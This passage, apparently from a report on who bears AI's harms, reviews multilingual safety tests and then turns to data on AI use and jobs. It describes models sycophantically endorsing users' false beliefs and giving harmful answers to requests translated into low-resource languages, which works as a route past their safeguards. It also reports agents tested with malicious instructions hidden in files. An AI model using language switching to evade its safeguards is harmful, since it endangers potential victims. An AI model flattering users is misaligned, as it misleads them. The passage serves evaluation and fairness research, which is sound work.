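Sabadin and colleagues measured both errors at once by running five freely available systems on public tests in eleven languages. Native speakers had written or checked the test sentences. One set contained hateful statements with no slurs, swearing or explicit insults, and the other contained harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as posts that quote a hateful remark to object to it. The systems were a list of offensive words, a conventional toxicity classifier and three guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether text is harmful, usually so that developers can filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

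The word list performed worst. It flagged 53% of the harmless English sentences and missed 61% of the hateful ones. It missed every hateful sentence in Arabic and Hindi. It missed the Hindi ones because the test's Hindi was in Latin letters, as much informal Hindi online is, and the list had Hindi words only in their traditional script. Since the list flagged nothing in Hindi, an auditor who counted only wrongful removals would have concluded that it treated Hindi speakers best.

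The researchers then used AUC, as the credit studies did, to measure how well each system separated the two sets. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table compares the guard models with the native speakers who labelled the same sentences.

| Language | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, larger | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
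| Average of nine languages, including English | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The gap in scores between the best- and worst-served languages grew with capability, from 0.20 for the small model to 0.33 for PolyGuard. It widened because the more capable models improved a great deal in nine languages and hardly at all in the other two. An upgrade could even leave Arabic and Hindi speakers less protected. The larger Qwen3Guard missed 63% of the hateful Arabic sentences and 77% of the Hindi ones, compared with 50% and 72% for the small version, although it missed fewer in each of the other nine languages.

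It is less clear why Hindi and Arabic gained so little, since both are among the 17 languages in PolyGuard's training data. Developers of guard models rely heavily on machine translations of English examples, and translation software normally writes Hindi in its own script, which might explain the Hindi result but not the Arabic one. The sentences were also readable. Native speakers told hateful sentences from the others well in both languages, and the toxicity classifier missed only 19% of the hateful Hindi sentences.

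PolyGuard also seems to give the clearest example of both errors falling on one language. It flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic sentences, more than in any other language, and missed 16% of the hateful ones, compared with at most 6% in every other language except Hindi. But Sabadin and colleagues show that even if ten languages all had a true error rate of 10%, tests with 100 sentences each would produce an average gap of about 9 points between the best and the worst by chance. When they allowed for this, PolyGuard's gap in missed hate was real, but its gap in harmless sentences flagged was no larger than chance would produce. The evidence that PolyGuard gave Arabic speakers less protection is therefore good, but the evidence that it also silenced them more than others is weak.

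The high error rates overstate how often these systems would fail on ordinary posts, because the researchers chose sentences that are hard to tell apart. Developers also built the guard models to judge requests to a chatbot, not to moderate social media. But all eleven languages have a fair amount of digital text, so the test probably understates the disadvantage of a language with less of it, like Quechua.

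### The safeguard gaps of 2023

A chatbot's own safeguards can fail in the same two ways, by answering harmful requests and by refusing harmless ones. Researchers have mostly measured the first. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, a set of harmful requests. It gave harmful answers to less than 1% of them in English, but 79% got a harmful answer in at least one of several low-resource languages. The highest rate for a single language was 53%. Low-resource languages have little digital text or labelled data to train on, however many people speak them.

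In a study from the same period, Yue Deng and colleagues created MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in English and nine other languages. They found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in those with plenty of data, even when the user was not trying to get around the safeguards. An ordinary user who asks about something dangerous in a low-resource language may therefore get less protection than an English speaker who asks the same question.

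### MultiJail in 2026

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated the MultiJail test on 13 models, most of them released in 2025, and collected 81,900 responses. In the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), 24.5% of answers were unsafe, compared with 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. A few of the models accounted for this small gap of 2.3 percentage points.

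| Model | Extra unsafe answers in low-resource languages, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B (Meta) | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B (LG) | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | +2.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B (Google) | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.0 and −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | −0.2 and −0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 | −0.1 and −1.1 |
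| Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 | −1.5 each |

Lee and colleagues write that all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had gaps within one point, but they report a gap of 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro. That is still small compared with the gaps of 2023. The three models with large gaps are all open, so anyone can download and run them. But five of the models with almost no gap are also open, so openness alone does not explain the large gaps. Two of the three are also very small, with about 8 billion parameters, though Gemma-2-9B is only slightly larger and did well.

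The statistics warrant some caution because Lee and colleagues mark only the differences for Qwen 3 and Mistral Large 3 as significant, even though two other models had larger gaps. Developers have also had access to MultiJail since 2023 and may have trained their models to refuse its requests, which could have closed the gap on the test but not elsewhere.

A model can also have a gap of zero because it is equally unsafe in every language. An average unsafe rate above 20% means that some of the 13 models failed often in English too.

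### When English is the least safe language

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested more models on MultiJail and tried to separate the causes of failure. They used item response theory, which exam boards use to estimate a student's ability and a question's difficulty at the same time. Here the models are the students, the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe reply is a correct answer:

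$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The function σ converts any number into a probability. The model's general safety is θ, and δ is how much safer or less safe it is in language *L* than in English. The opposing terms are β, how hard the request is to handle safely in English; γ, the difficulty the language adds to every request; and τ, the extra difficulty of that particular request in that language. The parameter α measures how sharply the request separates safe models from unsafe ones.

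In an invented example with α = 1, θ = 2 and β = 0, the model gives a safe reply in English 88% of the time. If another language raises β by 0.5 for every request and by a further 0.5 for this one, the rate falls to 73%. A raw failure rate alone would not show whether the model, the language or a badly translated request caused the drop in safe replies.

The team collected 1.9 million responses from 61 combinations of model and settings. English was the least safe language in 22 of them. These were all 16 versions of xAI's Grok, all four versions of DeepSeek and two of the five versions of Claude. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22% of the English requests and 12% of the Bengali ones. GPT models followed the older pattern more closely and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, but their overall unsafe rates were only about 4% to 7%.

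The researchers found signs that Grok had not understood the request in about 2% of its responses, too few to explain why it looked safer in Bengali. They also found that bad translation explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few severe mistranslations produced some of its most extreme values. Models were less consistent in low-resource languages, giving a safe answer to a request on one try and an unsafe answer on the next, which a test that asks each question once can miss.

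Results for Korean depend on the test. In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, which used 1,235 elaborate requests about matters such as weapons, terrorism and fraud, most of the 14 models produced less harmful content in Korean than in English. The researchers then reduced the requests to one or two plain sentences. Five closed models, available only through the developer's service, still answered fewer harmful requests in Korean, by an average of 4.5 percentage points, but five open models answered more, by 6 points. Four of those open models had shown no gap on MultiJail.

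Lee and colleagues suspect that the elaborate requests became somewhat less effective in translation because their writers had refined them against models in English. If so, translated tests can make a model's safeguards look stronger in other languages than they are. Lee and colleagues also found that models refused harmless questions more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often, so part of the extra safety may be a general reluctance to answer.

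### Safeguards in West African languages

MultiJail's low-resource languages are Asian and East African, and most of them have tens of millions of speakers or more. Evidence on West African languages is less reassuring, though some of it is limited. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. GPT-4o Mini, a cheaper OpenAI model from 2024, gave unsafe answers 18% of the time in English and 41% of the time in Yoruba. Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, were 15 points less safe in Pidgin than in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheaper Google model, showed almost no gap between English and either language.

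Several low rates in that test were misleading. Aya 101, an open model designed for many languages, looked 35 points safer in Yoruba than in English, but it understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests. It gives Yoruba speakers fewer harmful answers mainly because it misunderstands most of their requests, including harmless ones, so they also get hardly any useful answers.

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports much larger gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. The order matches the amount of digital text in each language, which fits the thin-data explanation. But the test had only 14 requests per language, so one request moves a rate by 7 points. Faruna also detected refusals by searching for English phrases, so a refusal written in Igala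 would count as a harmful answer. The English requests were also blunter than the others, so the comparison does not separate the effect of language from that of wording.

A larger test gives some support to the idea that Gemini 2.5 Flash is weaker outside English. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored 14 models from 0 to 1 for safety, on 670 English requests and on the full set of 2,680 requests in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53, followed by Llama 3 8B, from 0.61 to 0.53, and Qwen3-235B, from 0.67 to 0.60. Because a quarter of the full set is in English, these drops understate the difference between English and the other languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages.

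### Prompts written locally

Most of these tests use requests translated from English, and the translations usually keep the original scenario, laws, institutions and idea of what counts as harmful. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that this leaves out harms the English-speaking writers never thought of, and that no amount of automated testing will find them, because software that searches a fixed list of harms cannot find harms missing from it. He compares the problem to one with pulse oximeters, fingertip devices that estimate blood oxygen. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people, and the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

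The gaps between languages have narrowed since 2023, which suggests that fixing such problems after release, when users report them, works to some extent. Gaikwad argues that its success depends on who reports what, and in which language. Public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on news in English, so developers who learn from them will mainly fix the harms that English-speaking journalists have noticed.

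His experiment supports a narrower point, that a model's safeguards can be weaker in other languages than in English. Llama 3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to none of 75 English requests and to 35 of 375 (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. He used machine translation, and another AI model judged the answers, so a few of the 35 may be mistakes. The result agrees with the large gap Lee and colleagues found for the same model. The experiment does not test his main claim, because all the requests were originally written in English.

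For *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected translations of harmful requests and then rewrote them to sound natural in their own communities. The study compared the two versions by examining the internal activity of small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In such models, harmful requests in English produce internal activity that differs consistently from the activity produced by harmless ones, and researchers can measure how much of that difference reappears in another language.

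In every combination of model and language except Swahili in Llama (about 27%), less than 10% of it did. Rewriting the requests changed little, strengthening the signal in some cases and weakening it in others. In these models, most of the loss seems to come from the language itself and not from local references. This is some evidence against the view that literal translation hides the problem, at least in small models, where literal translation already exposes it. But the team did not measure the answers that users would see, and a model might recognise harm in Hausa through a different internal signal from the one it uses in English.

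### Flattery in 38 languages

A chatbot can also do harm by agreeing with a user's false or dangerous belief, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it in six open models and 38 languages, using 1.1 million test items. Each item paired a user's opinion with two ready-made replies, one that endorsed the opinion and one that declined or disagreed. The researchers recorded which reply the model assigned a higher probability, averaged over its tokens (the word fragments into which a model divides text). Because the models did not write the replies, poor grammar on their part could not affect the result.

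All six models favoured the flattering reply more often in the five least-served languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in well-served ones. The increase ranged from 11 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36 for Sarvam-M, a model for Indian languages. The increase was about the same on dangerous topics as on neutral ones. For Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, it was 18 points on neutral topics and 20 on subjects such as drug use and crime. Several models endorsed the user's view more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in the least-served languages.

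A model that could not read a language would choose between the replies roughly at random, which could raise a low rate towards 50% even if the model had no tendency to flatter. Random choice would not produce 70%, but a model might also prefer the agreeable replies because their wording was easier to predict. The test is therefore better evidence of the models' leanings than of what a Khmer speaker would read on the screen.

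The results also show that developers can close a gap between languages by training for the less-served ones. Sarvam-M was no more flattering in the less-served languages its developers had trained it for, such as Hindi and Tamil, than in the best-served ones. Google's Gemma 3 was almost as consistent. Both did much worse in languages outside that group. Supplying more training data seems to work here, whereas changes to training barely helped in credit scoring, where the shortage was of information in each person's file.

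### The safety institutes' joint tests

Governments have begun to run such tests together. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), safety institutes and government offices from nine members, including Singapore, Kenya, Japan and the European Union, tested two open chat models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Native speakers judged the replies. In the anonymised results, one model gave acceptable replies 85% of the time on average and the other 74%. Other languages scored slightly lower than English, generally by no more than 10 to 15 points, and this was true of Mandarin Chinese and Japanese as well as Kiswahili.

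The pattern varied by type of harm. The models were weakest at resisting deliberate attempts to override their instructions. At least one of them gave acceptable replies to these attempts only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. However, both models handled requests for private information worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 points. In some languages, the models opened with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions.

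Those warnings often misled the AI model that the institutes used as a second judge. Its verdicts differed from the human judges' on 19% of the Japanese replies and 15% of the Telugu ones. Most of the other studies described here rely on AI judges, and only some checked them against native speakers, so the small differences they report between languages are less reliable than the large ones.

The network's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) then tested two agents on 156 tasks in nine languages. Some tasks involved a request to commit fraud, some were innocent but hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page, and in some a careless agent could leak private information. The larger, closed model behaved acceptably in 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller, open one in 23%, both far below the rates for chat.

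English had a pass rate of about 40% for the two models together, only marginally ahead of the other languages. The advantage came from the larger model, and no other language was consistently better or worse across the kinds of task. With 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. The pass rate also mixes safety with competence, because an agent failed a harmless task if it refused it or could not operate the tools. Such breakdowns ended about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. Language gaps in agents' safety may appear once the agents are competent enough for researchers to measure those gaps properly.

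### Who gets the weaker safeguards

In both of the institutes' tests, the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of language, or more. The other evidence is similar. On MultiJail, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 protect Swahili and English speakers nearly equally, while Llama 3.1-8B protects Swahili speakers much less than English speakers. The gaps in 2026 are mostly in small, open or cheaper models, so they affect speakers of less-served languages who depend on those models.

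Speakers of these languages might have good reasons to depend on small open models. A developer in Kano or Phnom Penh who wants to build a health or farming app can run one without paying a fee for every question, and can keep it working with a poor connection. The app's users probably won't know which model is answering. These tests show a higher failure rate for some speakers, but they don't count users, so they don't show how much harm those speakers suffer. People in poorer countries also use AI less, which reduces their exposure.

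A safeguard failure in one language can also harm people who don't speak it. If a model gives a would-be poisoner useful advice in Hausa, the victim bears the harm. A determined attacker who speaks only English can use translation software to write in Hausa, so a weak safeguard in one language is a risk to people everywhere. The harm stays with the language's speakers when the user means no harm, such as when an assistant endorses a dangerous idea about medicine. It also stays with them when someone nearby intends harm, such as when a moderation system fails to catch abuse in romanised Hindi.

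## Who uses general-purpose AI and whose work it affects

Police departments, lenders and social platforms used the earlier systems on people who could rarely opt out. Most chatbot users chose to use one, so their exposure to its mistakes depends on how often they use it. AI companies now publish enough data to show roughly who these users are. Workers have less choice, because an employer or a customer can adopt AI without their agreement.

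### Measuring use

Anthropic publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Each one samples about a million conversations, which Claude itself sorts by task, and estimates users' locations from their internet addresses. To compare countries, Anthropic (2026) calculates a usage index:

$$\text{Usage index} = \frac{\text{country's share of Claude use}}{\text{country's share of working-age population}}$$

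The index works like the burden ratio, but it measures use instead of harm. Denmark's index of 2.1 means that Danes use Claude about twice as much as would be expected from the country's population.

India shows why adjusting for working-age population matters. According to Anthropic, it accounted for 5.8% of Claude use in November 2025, second only to the United States. But India also has about 990 million, or 23%, of the 4.3 billion people aged 15 to 64 outside China, where Anthropic does not operate. Dividing its share of use by its share of people gives an index of about 0.25 (0.058 / 0.23), though the exact value depends on which countries the total includes. Anthropic put India's index at 0.27 three months earlier, compared with 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada and 0.2 for Nigeria. India ranked 101st of the 116 countries with enough data to compare.

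The national figure also hides differences within India. Four states accounted for more than half of the country's Claude use, and 45% of India's tasks were related to software, the highest share of any country.

### Income and the gap between countries

In the 2025 data, Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher income per head had a usage index about 0.7% higher. At that rate, people in a country with twice the income per head would use Claude about 60% more. The gaps between countries barely changed from August to November 2025. By February 2026 they had widened slightly, and Anthropic (2026) reports that the top 20 countries' share had risen from 45% to 48%. This share is calculated by adding up each country's use per person, so Singapore counts as much as Indonesia despite its smaller population. If use per person were equal in all 116 countries, any 20 of them would account for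 17%.

US states have moved closer together. Anthropic modelled the change by assuming that each state's index moves towards 1 every quarter:

$$\text{Index}_{t} = (\text{Index}_{t-1})^{\beta}$$

From August to November 2025, the estimate of β was about 0.77. At that rate, a state's index would fall from 2 to 1.7 after three months and to 1.09 after two years. Measurement errors can make β look too low, because a state that scores high by chance will tend to score lower next time. The February data did show slower progress, and Anthropic now expects the states to reach roughly equal use in five to nine years instead of two to five. Income predicts use less well among states than among countries. The proportion of workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation in use among states.

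*What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) disputes that income explains the differences between countries. It divides countries into three income bands and excludes the Seychelles, whose very high index probably reflects people elsewhere routing their traffic through the islands. Among middle-income countries, the 0.7% figure falls to 0.44%, and income explains only about 17% of the variation in use. The article also criticises a *Financial Times* headline that said richer countries' greater use of AI risked deepening inequality, because Anthropic's report did not estimate effects on wages or output.

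The article is right about the headline, but its statistical argument is weaker. Countries within one band have similar incomes, so income would explain less of the variation in AI use inside each band even if Anthropic's overall relationship were correct. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also supports that relationship, finding a strong correlation between AI use and national income in separate data from Microsoft's products. Income seems to predict the difference in AI use between Norway and Uganda well, but the difference between two middle-income countries poorly.

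### Microsoft's count of users

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product in a given period, rather than counting conversations. It uses anonymous data from its own software and adjusts for the devices people own and how many are online. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) describes a widening divide between the Global North (broadly, richer countries) and the Global South. The second-quarter figures below come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

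| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North's rate divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in percentage points has widened by more than a quarter, but the last column has barely changed because use has grown at nearly the same rate in both groups.

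The table also implies that more than two-thirds of all users live in the Global South. Worldwide use was 18.8% in the second quarter, which is possible only if about a fifth of working-age people live in the North. A person in the North is 1.8 times as likely to use AI as a person in the South, but if every user ran the same risk, most of the people harmed by their own use would live in the South.

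Income is not the only influence on AI use. The United States ranked 21st in use in the first quarter of 2026, behind Hungary. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds lower use where low-resource languages dominate, as in Malawi and Laos, even after adjusting for income and internet access. The estimates are less certain where coverage is limited, which Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) reports for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

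### Age, sex and education

OpenAI's figures suggest a broader user base than Anthropic's. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, estimated that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025. Use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, although from a much lower base. Among users whose first names suggested their sex, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by July 2025. Among adults, those under 26 sent nearly half of the messages.

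By contrast, women made up only 12% of respondents in Anthropic's 2026 survey of about 9,700 Claude users. The survey left out infrequent users, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers. Women in the survey also handed whole tasks to Claude less often than men in similar occupations did. ChatGPT's records suggest that women and men are about equally exposed, whereas the Claude survey alone would suggest that men run nearly all the risk.

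Household surveys can cover every product and record income and education. Most of the detailed ones are from the United States. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 34% of US adults had used ChatGPT, including 58% of those under 30 and 10% of those 65 and over. The share was 52% among people with a postgraduate degree and 18% among those who had not gone beyond high school. In a national survey in August 2024, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that younger, better-educated and better-paid workers used generative AI more. In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey in February 2024, 50% of men and 37% of women had used it in the past year.

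Teenagers do not fit this pattern as neatly. In a Pew survey in autumn 2024, 31% of Black and Hispanic teenagers said they had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, compared with 22% of white teenagers. The technology is spreading so fast that these surveys are already old, but this result is a reason not to assume that groups harmed by earlier systems use chatbots less.

### What one company's data cannot show

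A country may rank low in Anthropic's data because its people prefer ChatGPT or a local product. The country figures cover only the consumer version of Claude and leave out the version that businesses build into their own software, which matters more for decision subjects. They also count conversations rather than people, so a few heavy users could raise a country's figure. The Economic Index compares countries and US states but does not report users' race or income, so it cannot show whether poor people in a rich country use Claude as much as their richer neighbours.

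Outside researchers have limited ways to fill these gaps. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that the analyses AI companies publish often answer the companies' own questions. It describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of Claude use and Anthropic collected the data.

The reports give some evidence about failure rates and losses. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was still about 4 points after Anthropic adjusted for the task, the model, the country and other factors. Claude judged which conversations succeeded. The data also left out people who had given up on Claude, so some of the gap may reflect who stays. If experience does help, people who start later will have more failed conversations at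 first. Later users also tend to bring lower-paid kinds of work.

Users in India delegated more decisions to Claude than users worldwide did on average. They could have done 84.6% of their tasks without AI, compared with 87.9% worldwide. Anthropic presents this as a sign of ambitious use, and it may well be, but people who could not have done a task alone are also less able to spot mistakes in it. People in poorer countries may therefore use Claude less often but lose more each time it fails.

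### People who do not use AI

Because use of general-purpose AI rises with income and education, better-off people face the risks of using it, such as wrong advice, earlier and more often. In this respect, general-purpose AI reverses the pattern of earlier algorithmic harms.

People without access avoid those harms but also miss the benefits. Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity, an internet connection or digital skills. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* suggests that developing countries can gain most by adapting cheap, specialised AI to local languages and needs. Under the harm formula, a person who never uses AI scores zero for these risks, the safest possible score, even if she dies of an illness that a chatbot would have recognised.

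Not owning a phone that can run a chatbot also does not fully protect her, because lenders, police officers and criminals can still use AI in ways that affect her.

*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Fan and Nguyen (2026), gives some idea of who uses AI in poor countries. Fan and Nguyen matched Claude conversations to occupations and measured how much the value of the time AI saves is concentrated in the better-paid ones. Their index is 0 if the gains are spread in line with employment and close to 1 if nearly all of them go to the best-paid occupations. It was 0.49 in the United States and 0.98 in Tanzania, where professionals make up fewer than 5% of workers. Claude's popularity with programmers probably inflates these numbers, but they still suggest that most Tanzanians who encounter Claude's work do so through a professional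 who used it, such as an official, a teacher or a lawyer, and have no way to check what it wrote.

### How researchers score a job's exposure

Economists use "exposure" to mean the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. It does not measure whether the worker gains or loses. The most widely used scores come from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues' 2024 study of jobs across the US economy. They took the list of tasks for each occupation from O*NET, a US government database, and asked both people and GPT-4 whether a language model could halve the time each task takes without lowering its quality. The usual version of the score gives full weight to tasks that meet this test with a chatbot alone and half weight to those that also need extra software built on top of the model.

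Suppose an insurance clerk has 20 tasks. A chatbot alone could halve the time for six of them, and a chatbot with extra software could do the same for eight more. Counting those eight at half weight gives the clerk a score of (6 + 0.5 × 8) / 20, or 50%. The score would be 30% if the eight were left out and 70% if they counted in full, so it depends heavily on how much software one expects companies to build.

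Language models handle text, numbers and code, so writing, analysis and programming score high on exposure to AI, while roofing and cleaning score close to zero. Jobs made up mostly of writing and analysis tend to pay better. Industrial robots, by contrast, replaced factory workers, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that each additional robot per thousand US workers lowered wages by about 0.4%. Around the same time, Michael Webb compared the wording of patents with job descriptions and found that robots mostly affected low-wage jobs, ordinary software middle-wage jobs and AI high-skilled ones. A forecast that AI would put the same workers at risk as earlier automation would therefore have pointed to the wrong occupations.

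Anthropic also measures observed exposure, the share of a job's tasks that people already do with Claude. By February 2026, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of jobs. The measure counts a task even if only a few people in the occupation use Claude for it. As AI spreads beyond programming, it is reaching lower-paid work, and Fan and Nguyen found that the average wage attached to a Claude conversation fell by 5.5% over 13 months.

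### Payroll records and young workers

Scores like these show where AI might change jobs, so finding out whether it has requires employment records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. It sorts occupations by exposure to AI and workers by age, and follows employment from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 until mid-2025.

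Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to that of workers the same age in the least exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations held steady or grew. The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 was almost 20% below its peak in late 2022. The losses were concentrated in occupations where, according to the Economic Index, people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. Pay hardly changed, so employers seem to have adjusted by employing fewer young people.

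A rival explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing more and less exposed young workers at the same company in the same month, since a company-wide hiring freeze would affect both groups. The pattern also remained when they left out technology companies. But this comparison cannot account for a shock that affects some junior jobs more than others within a company. If higher interest rates led firms to cancel new software projects but keep their sales teams, employment among junior programmers would fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

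Other studies have reached different conclusions. In 2025, Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini studied about 285,000 US companies and found that junior employment began to fall in 2023 at companies adopting generative AI, relative to others. The fall came mainly from reduced hiring, and dismissals did not rise. Also in 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption in the mix of US occupations. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to administrative records and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than about 1%. Fan and Nguyen also cite a 2026 survey of companies in four countries by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, in which most companies reported no measurable effect on employment or productivity.

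These results do not necessarily conflict. Workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations are only a few per cent of the US workforce, so a 13% fall in their employment would change the total by well under 1%, which a study of the whole labour market could easily miss. Microsoft, which sells coding tools, reports that the United States had a record 2.2 million software developers in 2025, 8.5% more than a year earlier, and that the number was still growing in early 2026. It takes this as a sign that cheaper programming may increase demand for programmers. But the total can rise while beginners find it harder to get a first job.

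The evidence for an effect on young workers is fairly strong, though the size of AI's contribution is still uncertain. If the effect is real, exposure scores alone would not have identified the people it falls on, because 24-year-old and 50-year-old programmers get the same score. Respondents to Anthropic's survey also seem to expect juniors to suffer more. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60% chance of losing theirs.

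Much larger effects are possible. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the US economy in 2030 under different assumptions. If AI roughly doubles economic growth, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages hold steady or rise. In the scenarios where growth is faster than any on record, society becomes far richer, but knowledge workers' wages and job prospects worsen.

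### Call centres

Call centres were among the first workplaces where researchers measured how generative AI affects workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant raised customer service agents' productivity by 15% on average, and that newer and less skilled agents gained most. This suggests that AI narrowed the gap between good and poor agents. But if each agent can handle more calls, a company may need fewer agents, an effect the study did not measure.

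The number of call centre workers worldwide has since fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs estimates in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026). The decline started in rich countries at about the time AI chatbots spread, which is consistent with AI causing it but does not prove it. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the people who moved to another job stayed in customer service, sales or office work, usually at lower pay.

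The Philippines, where call centres are a major employer, seems to contradict this. *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the industry added about 60,000 jobs in 2025, according to the local industry association. The association's figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because it includes accounting, data processing and other outsourced office work as well as call centres. The association also has an interest in presenting the industry as healthy. Both sets of figures could still be right if companies in rich countries are cutting their own call centres and sending some of the remaining work abroad. In that case, AI would harm American or British agents first, and Filipino agents only later, if chatbots take over the calls that companies now send abroad.

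### What losing a job costs

Two people whose jobs are equally exposed to AI can lose very different amounts if they are laid off. In an invented example, a financial analyst earns €5,000 a month and has a 6% chance of losing her job to AI. If she lost it, unemployment insurance would replace 60% of her pay and she would find an equally good job in three months, so she would lose €6,000. A clerk earns €2,000 a month and has only a 2% chance of losing his job. If he lost it, he would have no unemployment insurance, would need six months to find work, and would then earn 10% less for two years, so he would lose €16,800.

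| Invented example | Chance of losing the job | Cost if it happens | Expected loss | Expected loss in days of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 6% | €6,000 | €360 | about 2 |
| Clerk | 2% | €16,800 | €336 | about 5 |

The analyst is three times as likely as the clerk to lose her job, but their expected losses in euros are almost equal. Measured in days of pay, the clerk's expected loss is more than twice the analyst's.

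In 2026, Sam Manning, Tomás Aguirre and colleagues combined scores of US workers' exposure to AI with measures of how well they could cope with losing a job, including their savings, age, transferable skills and the number of jobs in their area. Of about 37 million workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, more than 26 million were better placed than the median worker to adapt. About 6 million were highly exposed and had little capacity to adapt. Most of them did clerical or administrative work, and 86% were women. The earlier harms from predictive policing, credit scoring and content moderation would have given little reason to expect that clerical workers would be especially at risk.

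Public support also depends on how someone is harmed. In the United States, unemployment insurance generally pays people who have lost a job and had earned enough beforehand. A graduate whom nobody hires usually gets nothing, although research on young workers suggests that reduced hiring accounts for much of the decline in their employment. In the Philippines, the official unemployment benefit pays half of a worker's insured salary for at most two months. If chatbots do replace Filipino call centre agents, losing a job could hurt them much more than it hurt the agents in richer countries who lost theirs first.

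## Users who are harmed by conversations and advice

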